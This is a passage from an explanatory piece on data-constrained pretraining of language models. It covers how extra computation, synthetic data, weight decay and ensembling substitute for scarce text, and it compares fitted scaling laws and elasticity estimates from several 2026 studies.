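More computation on the same text also helped when it was used to generate new training data. Kim and colleagues had a model generate text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The second model did much better than the first, although it had no new information about the world.

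To test whether such gains would last, the researchers repeated the main comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The exponent for text, β, was between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three methods. The better methods changed the coefficient B, so they reduced the text needed by about the same factor at every scale. In the economists' formula, this would be a fivefold rise in e with ρ unchanged. Each exponent comes from only four points, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

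The exponent for model size, α, did seem to change, but in a direction that makes it harder to do without data. With strong weight decay it was 1.02, three times the Chinchilla figure, so the benefit of a larger model arrives sooner and runs out sooner. Where text is the bottleneck, the elasticity is about 1/(1 + α), so it would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. This comparison is rough because the two exponents come from quite different experiments.

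Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text and found that the Chinchilla law fitted poorly. It implies that extra text helps small and large models equally, whereas in their experiments it helped large models more. With N and D in billions, their own law is

loss = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/D^0.697)^0.179.

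The outer exponent doesn't affect which combinations give the same loss, so the elasticity depends only on the two inner ones and lies between 0.56 and 0.59. The law implies that all of these combinations reach a loss of about 3.34:

| Tokens of text | Model size needed (parameters) |
|---|---|
| 400 million | 73 million |
| 200 million | 123 million |
| 100 million | 1.3 billion |
| 91 million | Unlimited |

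Halving the text from 400 million tokens to 200 million requires a model less than twice as large. Halving it again requires one about ten times as large, and below 91 million tokens no model is large enough.

When Xu and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to the same 20 training results, the exponents implied an elasticity between 0.66 and 0.77. So the estimate depends somewhat on the formula, even when the data come from a controlled grid instead of historical records. Their own law fits much better, with a typical error of 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla law.

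Xu and colleagues also tested an improved training method, in which the model trains on text with random words hidden as well as on the normal text. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times at 100 million. The improvement again looks mostly like a rise in e.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which compared a new training method with an earlier one on 100 million tokens. The earlier method kept settings such as weight decay the same at every scale. Its loss was lowest, at 3.35, with about 10¹⁹ operations, and more computation than that made the results worse. The new method adjusted the settings to the scale and averaged several models, which lowered the loss to 3.27 with the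 same computation and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

This is a small-scale version of Charles Jones's long run. The earlier method suited a modest amount of computation, and researchers invented one that suits much more, so computation can now replace text over a range where it previously couldn't. But averaging more models also has a limit. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of models roughly halved the remaining benefit, so with 300-million-parameter models and 200 million tokens, even an unlimited number would have left the loss at about 3.27.
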